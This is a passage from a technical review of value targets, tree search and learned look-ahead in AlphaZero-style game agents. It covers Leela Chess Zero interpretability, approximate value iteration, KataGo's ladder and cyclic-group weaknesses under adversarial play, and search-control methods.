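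Silver and colleagues rated the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo in full-size Go when it searched for five seconds per move. Without search, the same network always played the move with the highest probability and rated 3,055. With a lead of 2,130 points, the version with search should win practically every game.

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's policy network had an Elo rating of 3,055, only 89 points below the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which searched on 176 GPUs. The network had learned from 29 million games played with search, and it could reproduce much of the strength of that play by evaluating each position once.

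None of these figures measures what the value target can do by itself. An agent that plays without search chooses moves using only its policy network, whose strength comes from imitating searches that used the value network. Distant consequences that affected those searches can therefore still affect the agent's moves.

### A search that ignores the policy network

Hamrick and colleagues came closer to testing the value network alone by replacing the tree search of trained agents with breadth-first search. This method tries every action at one depth before it goes deeper, whatever the policy network recommends. It keeps the highest value it finds instead of an average, and picks the action with the highest score.

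Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even with the real simulator, so errors in the learned model were not the cause. In Sokoban, which has five actions, an agent that used five simulations to try each action once and then chose by the value network played substantially worse than the policy network without search.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value network's training data. The network learns from positions that the agent reaches, and the agent rarely takes actions to which its policy gives a low probability. The network's estimates for positions after those actions can be badly wrong, and breadth-first search evaluates all of those positions.

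For example, suppose the policy's favourite action is worth 0.8 and the other four are worth 0.3. The value network is accurate about the favourite, but its errors on the other four are random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each bad action then has a 16 percent chance of getting a higher estimate than the good one. With four such actions, an agent that picks the highest estimate makes a serious mistake on half of its moves.

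The theory of one-move search with exact values still holds, but it requires correct values for every action the search compares. MuZero's targets make the values roughly right for the actions it usually takes. A one-move search is more likely to work with a network trained for it, for example by value iteration, which sets each target by comparing all available actions. In MuZero's ordinary search, the policy network keeps most simulations away from the positions where the value network is least reliable. He et al. found that the policy network protects the search from errors in the learned model in the same way.

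### Look-ahead inside the network

All these experiments measure look-ahead by the moves that the search program examines. A neural network might also work out some future moves internally while it processes a single position. If it does, an agent with no search still looks ahead, and an agent whose search is capped at two moves can look more than two moves ahead.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such calculation in Leela Chess Zero. They studied its policy network without the tree search. The network has 15 layers, keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, and was trained on the results of searches by an earlier Leela model.

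"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solves and a smaller version of it does not. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook mates on h4. A network that looks ahead should contain some information about h4 before White plays the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added or removed, in which the solution no longer works. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less the network favoured the right move. At the tenth layer, copying the square where the player's second move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the right first move by a factor of about 6.6 on average, enough to reduce a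 probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the unrelated square with the largest effect lowered the odds by a factor of only about 1.7.

Two other tests pointed the same way. In the twelfth layer, a component often passes information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. Setting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the odds of the right move by a factor of more than 4.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent when trained on a network with random parameters.

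This is good evidence that the network uses information about a later move in these positions. It doesn't show how common that is, because Jenner and colleagues selected hard puzzles that Leela gets right. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh plies of a line in a chess network, though they weakened with distance and the seventh seemed close to the limit. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions, disturbing a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it compares the two. The results varied widely with the type of position, and the network relied on different components for checkmates than for other tactics. Cruz concludes that his methods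 can't settle whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

Seven plies of look-ahead is a lot for a network that processes the board once, but it is less than a tenth of a typical 80-ply game. The network can account for later consequences only through what it has learned about similar positions. The finding comes from one family of chess networks, and these studies did not examine MuZero's networks on Atari or Go.

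The complication is most likely to affect Hamrick and colleagues' results in Sokoban. Their Sokoban agent used a recurrent network, which repeatedly processes its own output, with a design from earlier work on planning without a model. Other researchers have since reported signs of planning inside networks that play Sokoban. A two-step search may have done well there partly because the network did some of the searching.

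### When the network finds the move and plays another

External search is still useful when a network looks ahead internally. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network and read off the move it would have chosen after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last one.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. Information about later moves was present and still affected the output, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The last layers nevertheless favored a safer move. In 87 percent of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network played a quiet move instead. Shifting the network's internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7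 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

The preference for safety is usually sensible, but it fails in the rare positions where the winning move looks reckless. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network rated about 600 Elo points above the one that stopped a layer earlier.

In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the value part of the same network rated the position after the right move as more likely to win than the position after the move the policy part ranked first. A depth-one search comparing just those two moves would therefore have corrected almost all of the errors. This does not contradict the collapse of breadth-first search in Hamrick and colleagues' agents, because the comparison here is between two moves, one of them the solution to a puzzle the network has partly learned, rather than among all legal moves.

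Whether the search reaches that comparison depends on the policy network's probabilities. Suppose there are two moves, and the search uses the selection rule from the worked example for AlphaZero, with c = 1 and an untried move counted as 0. The wrong move has an average value of 0.2 so far. If the policy network gives the right move a probability of 5.8 percent, as Leela did in one of the forgotten puzzles, the search first tries it after 37 simulations. At 1 percent, it first tries it after 581. A search of 50 simulations would therefore try the right move in the first case but not in the second, although it is only one move away in both.

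Sandmann and colleagues confirmed that Leela solves the forgotten puzzles with enough search, and that the last layer's preference makes this take longer. They also ran the search that Leela uses to produce its training data. On average, it gave 93.1 percent of its simulations to the right move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the targets would have taught the network the solution.

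### Corrections and better games

These cases suggest that search can still help when the value network already accounts for the distant future. During play, it checks the policy network's first choice against the value of the positions that follow, and it replaces a doubtful estimate with estimates of later positions, which the network may judge more accurately. This adds thousands of Elo points in Go but helps very little in most of the video games. During training, the same corrections serve as targets for the policy network, and search also leads the agent to positions that a weaker player would not have reached. In Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, reaching those positions helped about as much as the policy targets did.

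Both depend on the value network being right somewhere within the search's range. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with Minipacman agents that had trained on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played in new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for the agents that had seen the fewest mazes, but scores still levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. At 3,125 simulations they began to fall again. Because the simulator reproduced the maze exactly, the remaining errors came from the policy and value networks.

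## Training the value network on other targets

Hamrick and colleagues varied the search but kept the form of the value target fixed within each task. Other researchers have changed what the value network of an AlphaZero-like player learns to predict. AlphaZero's target, the final result z, covers the whole game but also reflects every mistake either player makes before the game ends.

### Random moves in the label

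Some of those mistakes are deliberate, because AlphaZero chooses its training moves at random, in proportion to the search's visit counts, but always plays the most-visited move in a match. In training, it can therefore choose a weak move that received 5 percent of the simulations and lose a won game. The label −1 records that loss, which the program would have avoided in a match.

Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* (2020), looked for targets without this flaw. AlphaZero stores only the visit counts from each search, but the search tree also contains value estimates, which don't depend on the moves that the players go on to draw. Willemsen and colleagues compared z with three targets taken from the tree:

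- Soft-Z is the average value at the root, over all simulations.
- A0C, which comes from a version of AlphaZero for continuous actions, goes one step down the tree along the most-visited move and takes the average value there.
- A0GB, short for AlphaZero with greedy backups, follows the most-visited move at every position until the tree ends, and takes the network's estimate of that leaf.

Suppose a search runs 100 simulations. The most-visited move gets 60 of them, with an average value of 0.45, and the other 40 simulations average 0.075. The path of most-visited moves ends at a leaf that the network rates at 0.6. The player then samples a weaker move and loses the game. The table gives the four targets for this position and Willemsen and colleagues' ranking of their bias and noise.

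| Target | Value in the example | Play that the target describes | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | −1 | Training games, random moves included | High | High |
| Soft-Z | 0.30 | The search, including moves it tried only to explore | Highest of the tree targets | Lowest |
| A0C | 0.45 | The most-visited move, then the search as above | In between | In between |
| A0GB | 0.60 | The most-visited move at every step | Lowest | Highest of the tree targets |

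Bias here means how much the play that a target reflects differs from match play. Noise means how much the target would vary if the program repeated the game. The A0GB target depends on a single leaf, and the search visited the positions near the end of the path to that leaf only a few times.

Training on the tree targets, unlike training on z, can make the value estimates diverge, because the tree targets bootstrap, they describe a different way of playing from the one that produced the data, and a neural network has to fit them. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this combination the "deadly triad".

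Willemsen and colleagues first tested the targets on a small grid, where an agent earns 0.1 for moving right all the way along a path. Stepping off the path at any point ends the episode, with a reward of 0 on one side and −1 on the other. They stored values in a table instead of a network and trained each version on 40,000 episodes, with 100 simulations per move. Only the agent with greedy backups learned to prefer moving right in every position. It visited one position far along the path 540 times in training, compared with 106 times for A0C, 43 for soft-Z and 14 for z.

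A rough calculation shows why z fails here. Suppose the path takes eight moves, and on each move the agent is equally likely to step off either side. Once the chance of stepping into the −1 exceeds about 1 percent per move, walking the path is worth less than 0 on average, so the agent does better by leaving at once. In a search of 100 simulations, one or two visits to the bad move are enough to produce that chance. The resulting values are correct for the way the agent behaves in training, but not for an agent that always takes its best move. They also keep the agent away from the positions where it could learn better values.

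The results on board games were less clear. In Connect Four and 6×6 Breakthrough (a race to the opponent's back row), the agents trained on z learned significantly more slowly than the others and ended up weaker. The three tree targets performed almost equally well. Willemsen and colleagues had tuned the exploration settings on Connect Four with z as the target, which should have favored z. When they varied the randomness of the training moves, the strength of agents trained on A0GB changed less than that of agents trained on z, as expected if random moves cause z's disadvantage.

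They suggest that noise may matter more than bias when a small network and limited computation keep the program far from perfect play. Their result may apply less well to DeepMind's AlphaZero, because averaging over tens of millions of games removes most of the noise in z but leaves the bias from random moves.

### One-move backups without a tree

A0GB still needs a tree search at every move. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, removed the search from training altogether. Their program, AVI (for approximate value iteration), has a value network and no policy network. In each position s it tries every legal move a, evaluates the resulting position f(s, a), and sets the target

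$$y(s) = \max_a \left[\, R(s,a) - \gamma\, V(f(s,a)) \,\right]$$

R is the result if the move ends the game and 0 otherwise. The minus sign is there because V rates a position for the player to move, who is the opponent after the move. If three moves lead to positions worth −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 to the opponent, the target is 0.4.

In training, AVI plays its best-scoring move 70 percent of the time and a random move otherwise. The random moves don't affect the label, because the target is based on the best move whether or not the program plays it. This much randomness would badly distort labels taken from the final result. With 20 moves left, the chance that neither player plays a random move is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

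Boige and colleagues compared AVI with their own AlphaZero, trained on z with 32 to 512 simulations per move. Both programs used the same basic network, stored the same number of positions and made the same number of training updates. Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides, are small enough for perfect solvers. This allowed three measurements against the true values:

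- Value error is the average gap between the network's value and the true value, over a fixed set of positions.
- Regret is how much true value a player loses, on average, with a single choice of move.
- Error rate is the share of full games against the solver in which a player gets a worse result than the opening allows, such as a draw from a won position.

| | Connect Four | 7×7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
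| AVI's value error | Lower than AlphaZero's at every search budget | Lower than AlphaZero's at every search budget |
| AVI's regret and error rate | Close to the strongest AlphaZero versions | Lower than every AlphaZero version |
| AVI's score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations (−1 to +1) | −0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Network evaluations per move, AVI and that AlphaZero | At most 7, and 512 | At most 49, and 512 |
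| Training time, AVI | About 2 hours | About 20 hours |
| Training time, AlphaZero | 3 hours to 2 days | 20 hours to 4 days |

Hex has no draws, so a score of 0.38 means that AVI won about 69 percent of its games. The training times are only a rough guide because the runs used different machines. More simulations improved AlphaZero's values, but even with 512 simulations its value error stayed above AVI's, and the gap grew during training. AVI's training was stable in all 20 runs on each game, even though AVI combines all three elements of the deadly triad.

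The value error alone would overstate AVI's advantage, because solvers give the result of perfect play, which AVI's target is meant to approximate and z is not. The main test positions also came from random play, and a program that makes 30 percent of its moves at random encounters more such positions than one that follows a search.

The value-swap test avoids most of this problem. Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's policy network and tree search, and replaced only the leaf estimates with AVI's. AlphaZero then made fewer errors against the solver in both games, across the range of search budgets. In Connect Four, they also ran a plain minimax search with each value network, without a policy network. Both players improved with search depth, but the one using AVI's values remained markedly stronger.

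The next experiments used Othello and 9×9 Go, which have no practical perfect solver. The opponent was MiniZero, a published AlphaZero implementation, with 200 simulations per move. With one-move look-ahead, AVI improved steadily but remained weaker than MiniZero. Using AVI's value network inside MiniZero's search made MiniZero stronger in both games. One-move look-ahead spreads its evaluations evenly over all legal moves, while a tree search can concentrate on the promising ones.

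These results seem to conflict with the collapse of breadth-first search in Hamrick and colleagues' agents. But AVI, unlike MuZero, compares all legal moves when computing its targets, and its random moves add neglected positions to the training data.

Deep search during training also raised those agents' scores, but they played with a policy network that had learned from the search, and AVI has no policy network. Boige and colleagues conclude that search may be more useful for choosing moves during play than for learning values.

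The value-swap test shows that AVI's values were better, but not why. The two programs use different targets and also play different moves in training, and AlphaZero's network has to learn a policy as well as a value. Training a network on each kind of target, using the same games, would come closer to isolating the target's effect.

### How the end of the game reaches a one-move target

A one-move target contains a real result only when the move ends the game. The result reaches earlier positions through successive estimates, as in MuZero's 200-step corridor. A game of Connect Four lasts at most 42 moves, so exact value iteration, which updates every position in each round, would need at most 42 rounds.

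AVI had far more rounds than that. The settings that Boige and colleagues published imply about 9,400 rounds of 16,384 positions each. Their program keeps the latest million positions with their old targets, so each target stays in use for about 61 rounds. Even if the result moved back only one move each time all the stored positions were replaced, it would reach the empty board after about 2,600 rounds.

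The discount matters more for what the final values mean. Boige and colleagues include γ in their equations but do not state the value they used. The Hex solver suggests that they didn't discount, because it determines who wins but not how soon, which isn't enough to calculate a position's true discounted value.

A moderate discount would also do less harm here than in AlphaZero. In a game without chance, a forced win has a positive value at any γ above 0, a draw is worth 0 and a forced loss has a negative value. With γ = 0.99, a forced win on the 41st move is worth 0.67, still more than a draw. A discounted AlphaZero accepts bad gambles because its values average over uncertain results, but the true values of perfect play involve no such uncertainty.

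The problem returns when the network's estimates are inaccurate. With γ = 0.9, the same win would be worth 0.015, so an error of a few hundredths could put it below a draw.

Without a discount, the general bound on errors in bootstrapped values gives no limit, but in a short game the number of moves limits the error. If each backup adds an error of at most 0.01, the estimate for the empty Connect Four board can be off by at most 0.42, because at most 42 backups separate it from the end of the game. The same reasoning gives no useful limit for an Atari game of 27,000 decisions. The experiments did not include 19×19 Go or chess, where games last much longer than in Connect Four.

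Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also biases the result upward. Suppose all seven moves in a position have a true value of 0, and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.135. In a one-player game, each step back can add another 0.135, so the estimate can be about 1.35 too high after ten steps.

In a two-player game, each successor one move earlier looks 0.135 too good for the opponent and therefore 0.135 too bad for the player to move. Choosing the best of them adds about 0.135, so the errors cancel. Boige and colleagues suggest that this cancellation may be one reason AVI trains stably, though they did not test it. If they are right, AVI might do worse on single-player tasks such as Atari.

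A short target can therefore also reflect how a board game ends. The discount and the point where training stops an episode both affect which rewards the value estimates eventually include.

Suppose a forced win takes 40 moves, but training stops every game after 30 and scores it as a draw. The network then learns the value 0 for the line that leads to the win, with either the final-result target or the one-move target. If the program instead scores the stopped game with the network's estimate of its last position, the network can still learn that the line wins, provided that other training games start close enough to the win to reach it.

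A value target can also be wrong because of the moves it assumes. On Willemsen and colleagues' grid, z covered the whole episode but still gave the wrong answer, because it reflected play that included random steps. A0GB found the right answer by following the best moves in the search tree.

### Chomp: too little information in the result

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, studied Chomp, a game in which a few precise moves decide the result. Two players take turns choosing a square on a grid. Each choice removes that square and everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the top-left corner loses. To keep a winning position, a player has to leave the opponent in a losing position on every turn.

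On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. AlphaZero played this way on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where this method doesn't apply, its first move was wrong in all 60 test games on each board.

Kong and colleagues then added a third term to AlphaZero's loss to push the policy network towards the moves a perfect solver recommends. They did the same in Connect Four. The table compares the programs with the solver in 60 full games per row, and in a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

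| Game | Training | Moves that match the solver | Games without a mistake | Plies before the first mistake | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 0 | 50.0% |
| | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 11.9 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 0 | 40.0% |
| | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | – | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 0.9 | 58.9% |
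| | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 5.3 | 76.8% |

The extra term changes what the policy network learns and leaves the value target at z. The experiment therefore shows that training on the final result and the search was not enough, but it doesn't compare value targets. The extra term also requires a solved game. On the 10×11 board, the agent that made no mistakes from the starting position still chose wrong moves in about a sixth of the random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that the agent may never have reached positions like those through perfect play.

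They also checked how often a game's result contradicts the true value of its positions. In Connect Four with standard training, the player to move won from 14.4 percent of truly lost positions because the opponent failed to take advantage. Training on z would label all of these positions as wins. The share was 3.1 percent on the 9×10 Chomp board and 4.3 percent on the 10×11 board.

Wrong labels of this kind can't fully explain the failures, because the solver's moves did not reliably remove them. The share rose to 17.4 percent in Connect Four and 14.0 percent on the 9×10 board, and fell to zero only on the 10×11 board. The count also excludes losses from winning positions. In one published 9×10 game, the first player missed the winning move at the start and eventually had to take the corner. In training, that game would have labelled a winning starting position a loss.

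Short training is another possible cause. Kong and colleagues generated 7,000 self-play games per run in Chomp and 14,000 in Connect Four, whereas Boige and colleagues' settings imply at least 3.6 million Connect Four games. Kong and colleagues' runs had too few games to average out much of the noise in z, and early mistakes had little time to disappear. Their results are good evidence that a network learns slowly from z when one early move decides the game, but weaker evidence that it would still fail after long training.

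### Extra predictions and blended targets

Developers who want the strongest possible program often keep the final result, z, as a target and add other information. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, also trains its network to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. On a full-size board, the ownership target supplies 361 labels for each position, compared with one from z. If White wins by half a point after losing a corner, z records only the win, but the ownership labels also record the lost corner. The developers found that these targets made learning more efficient.

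The program also has outputs that predict an average of the values its own searches will find over the coming moves, with the most weight on the nearest ones. If a fight will be settled within ten moves, the searches after it reflect who came out ahead, whereas the final result may come 150 moves later and depend on many other events. The near-future target is therefore much less noisy than the final result, but it is only as accurate as the searches it averages.

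Because these are separate outputs, the main value output can still be trained on z. The short-term labels affect it only through the parts of the network that all the outputs share.

Leela's developers blend the two kinds of information in a single label:

$$y = (1 - \alpha)\,z + \alpha\,q$$

Here q is the search's average value at the root, the same quantity as soft-Z, and α is its weight. In the example with four targets, z was −1 and q was 0.30, so α = 0.5 gives a label of −0.35. This weighting halves the noise from z, so if q has little noise of its own, about a quarter as many games give the same precision. But half of any bias in q also enters the label.

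After researchers at Oracle trained a value network on q, the Leela developer Cyanogenoid took up the idea in *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (2018). The post relates it to knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. When q is the target, the search can act as the teacher. A search value of 0.30 can show that the position is slightly better for the player to move, which a single game result of −1 cannot.

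The closest measurement of the benefit comes from Willemsen and colleagues, who found that networks learned faster from soft-Z than from z in Connect Four and Breakthrough. Soft-Z is the case α = 1, and they tested it on small games with short training, so the result doesn't show which blend would be best for chess.

Keeping some weight on z can also help correct errors that the search misses. If the network misjudges a whole type of position and the search doesn't reach far enough to discover the mistake, q repeats the error, and training on q alone reinforces it. The rules of the game determine z, so it can differ from the network's estimate even when every estimate in the search tree is wrong in the same way.

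## Positions the value network misjudges

Training on the final result corrects a wrong estimate only if the program's own games reach the position and end in a way that contradicts the estimate. Some of the strongest Go programs were trained on final results and still make large errors in certain kinds of position. In those positions, the search has to find the distant consequences that the value network misses.

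If a player is going to lose a large group of stones in 60 moves, but the value network's estimate reflects this only when the capture is 10 moves away, the search has to look 50 moves ahead before any leaf value reflects the loss. In positions the network misjudges, the effective planning horizon is therefore little more than the search depth, even if the value target covers the whole game.

### Ladders

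In Go, players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, and a player captures connected stones by filling every empty point next to them. A ladder is a chase that can cross the whole board. It starts when the attacker leaves a stone with only one empty point beside it. The defender extends to that point and now has two empty points, and the attacker fills one of them. These moves repeat in a diagonal zigzag. If the chase reaches the edge, the defender runs out of empty points and loses all the stones. If it reaches another of the defender's stones first, the defender connects to it, gains an extra empty point and escapes. A single stone in the far corner can therefore determine whether the defender should run or give up the first stone.

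A ladder takes four plies, two by each player, to cross each line of the board. A ladder from near one corner to the opposite one crosses about 14 lines, so a search without help from the value network has to follow it for about 56 plies. A routine that reads only ladders needs little compute to do this, because each player usually has one or two moves to consider.

A general tree search also spends simulations on other moves. If the policy network gives every correct ladder move a probability of 90 percent, and the search follows those probabilities, about one simulation in 365 reaches the end, or four of the 1,600 that AlphaGo Zero ran per move. At 80 percent, about one in 270,000 does. In the 90 percent case, if the four leaves at the end score −1 and the others score 0.2, the average falls by only 0.003. The search gets closer to the end as the players continue the ladder, but halfway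 through, the defender has added 14 stones to a group that will be captured.

Human beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. Ladders are probably hard to learn from final results because a single stone 14 lines away can reverse a position's value, while the result also depends on everything else that happens in the game. In a convolutional network such as AlphaGo Zero's, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so the effect of the distant stone has to travel through at least 14 layers. AlphaGo Zero's network had enough layers, but it had to learn to use them this way.

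*ELF OpenGo* (2019), a paper on Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, tests the program on 100 difficult ladder positions, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*. The program generally played ladders better with 6,400 simulations per move than with 1,600, but it still made mistakes, even late in training.

Two other studies tested whether trained networks represent ladders internally. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) froze trained networks, then trained a small extra output on 1.66 million ladders from recorded games to predict whether the defender escapes. This output can succeed only if the frozen network already contains information about the ladder. The paper concludes that AlphaZero-like Go programs struggle to recognise ladders fully. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language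 Annotations* (2022), ladders were by far the hardest of four Go patterns to detect from a network's internal activity. They were easier to detect in a network trained by reinforcement learning than in one trained to imitate human moves.

One of the inputs to KataGo's network marks the stones that a ladder can capture, so the network doesn't have to work this out from the board.

### A group that looks safe

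KataGo has no such input for another kind of group it misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that its value network can rate a large group as safe when the group's stones form a closed ring and the opponent is about to capture them. They discovered the error by training an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo's strongest network at the time, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting this error.

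In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. More search did help, but slowly:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

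Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Ten million simulations is about 2,400 times as many and takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's win rate at ten million comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

Averaging over many leaves doesn't remove this error, because the network rates the group as safe in almost every position before the capture. A simulation corrects the average only if it follows the right moves nearly to the end of the fight.

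The error extends beyond a few exact positions and beyond one program. A Go expert among the researchers studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either. Human players have since used the weakness to beat both programs.

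Self-play may preserve the error because both players use the same network. If neither recognises that the group is in danger, neither attacks it, and the game can end with the group still on the board and a result that agrees with the wrong estimate.

### Training against the error

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions that contained the weakness, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 simulations per move. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated networks, it began to win again by exploiting a slightly different version of the same error.

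Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In this defence, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. The table gives the win rates of adversaries that had trained further against each defended network.

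| Defended network | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, end of 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made the error harder to exploit, since the original network lost 97 percent of its games at 4,096 simulations. But they didn't correct it for the whole class of positions. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of its games against each adversary it had trained on, yet it lost again when the rings were a different size or had different stones inside, changes that look minor to a human player. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defended network's computation, won 81 percent of its games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but was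 less effective when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer. The new network reached professional strength but had the same weakness, so they consider self-play training a likely cause.

In some positions, the KataGo network from the end of 2023 also makes an unrelated error, giving up two stones for nothing. The rules then forbid it to capture a stone back, and a dead opposing group comes back to life. An adversary that induced this mistake won 91 percent of its games at 512 simulations, but more search protected KataGo better against this attack than against the ring weakness.

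*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists ladders and vulnerability to adversaries among the known imperfections of AlphaZero-style programs. Its solvers compute exact answers to problems about whether a group of stones can survive. These answers could be used in Go as tablebases are in chess, to find a network's errors even when no opponent has exploited them.

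### A maze that changes after training

Value estimates that were accurate in training can also become wrong when the environment changes. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero agents on 8×8 mazes with two walls, each with one gap, and a reward of 1 at the exit. They then tested the agents with the gaps moved. The search used the new maze's rules, but the policy and value networks stayed the same. The value targets were two-step returns with γ = 0.95, so the experiment tests bootstrapped estimates rather than values learned from final results.

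In the changed maze, the highest estimates may lie along a route that is now closed. Suppose the network gives the square in front of a closed gap a value of 0.6, and a square on the open route 0.3. Bumping into the wall leaves the agent where it is and delays it by one step, which reduces the discounted value by only 5%. A line with one bump therefore scores 0.57, and one with ten scores 0.36. The closed route scores below the open one only after 14 bumps in a row, so a search that spreads its simulations widely takes a long time to find the mistake.

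Standard AlphaZero did worst when the researchers moved both gaps to the opposite sides, and a larger search budget hardly helped. Removing the policy network's influence improved the results in some mazes, but they remained far below those of a modified search that Tamassia and Böhmer call Extra-Deep Planning. It makes three changes:

- It drops the exploration bonus, so simulations keep following the line with the best average and the tree grows deep.
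- It keeps the relevant part of the search tree after each move instead of starting again.
- It removes any action that leads back to a state already visited on the same line.

With all three changes, the agents played almost optimally even with few simulations. Without the third, performance in the two hardest tests fell to around zero at every search budget, because the search kept bumping into the wall and even a tree of 512 nodes didn't get past it.

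Search depth decides the outcome in these mazes because the value estimates are wrong but the search uses the correct rules. In MuZero, the learned model could also be out of date. The mazes are small, however, and the network could not detect that the gaps had moved because its only input was the agent's coordinates. A network that could see the walls and had trained on many different mazes might need much less correction from the search.

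### Starting games from other positions

Developers can train the network on positions that ordinary self-play neglects instead of searching more deeply. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, note that AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position and, in the version they study, picks moves at random only near the start. Its training positions therefore vary little late in the game. Each full game also supplies only one independent result, however many positions it contains.

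The Go-Exploit method keeps an archive of earlier positions. Some self-play games begin at the normal starting position, and the rest begin at a position drawn at random from the archive. The archive holds positions from played games in one version and positions that appeared only in the search tree in another. The value target is still the game's final result.

Go-Exploit's games were shorter than AlphaZero's, so it completed about twice as many with the same amount of training data. In Connect Four, it averaged more than 323 games per training step, compared with 147 for AlphaZero.

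Trudeau and Bowling then measured the squared difference between each network's values and the results of 500 self-play games from the normal starting position. In 9×9 Go, this error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for the four versions of Go-Exploit, even though AlphaZero trains only on games that start from that position. For positions from the search tree, where the search uses the value estimates, the error was 0.244 for AlphaZero and between 0.165 and 0.179 for Go-Exploit.

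Go-Exploit also won 64 to 67 percent of its games against AlphaZero at the end of training in 9×9 Go, and 59 to 64 percent in Connect Four. In Go, it had won 75 to 80 percent a third of the way through training, so much of the benefit was faster learning. KataGo's method of varying the starting positions improved AlphaZero only slightly in Connect Four.

### Returning to the largest errors

A random archive contains many positions that the network already evaluates correctly. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, start games from the positions where the program was most wrong. They measure this with a quantity they call regret:

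$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\left(V(s_i) - z\right)^2$$

Here V(s_i) is the search's value for the move it chose at position s_i, z is the final result, and T marks the end of the game. Regret is therefore roughly the average squared error from position s_t onwards. If the search value is 0.8 throughout, each term is 3.24 after a loss and 0.04 after a win.

The program can calculate regret only for positions it has played through to the end. An additional network output ranks the other positions in its search trees by their likely regret. The program keeps a small store of high-ranking positions, starts half of its games from them and updates their regret after each replay. Once the program has learned to handle a position, that position's regret falls and the program returns to it less often.

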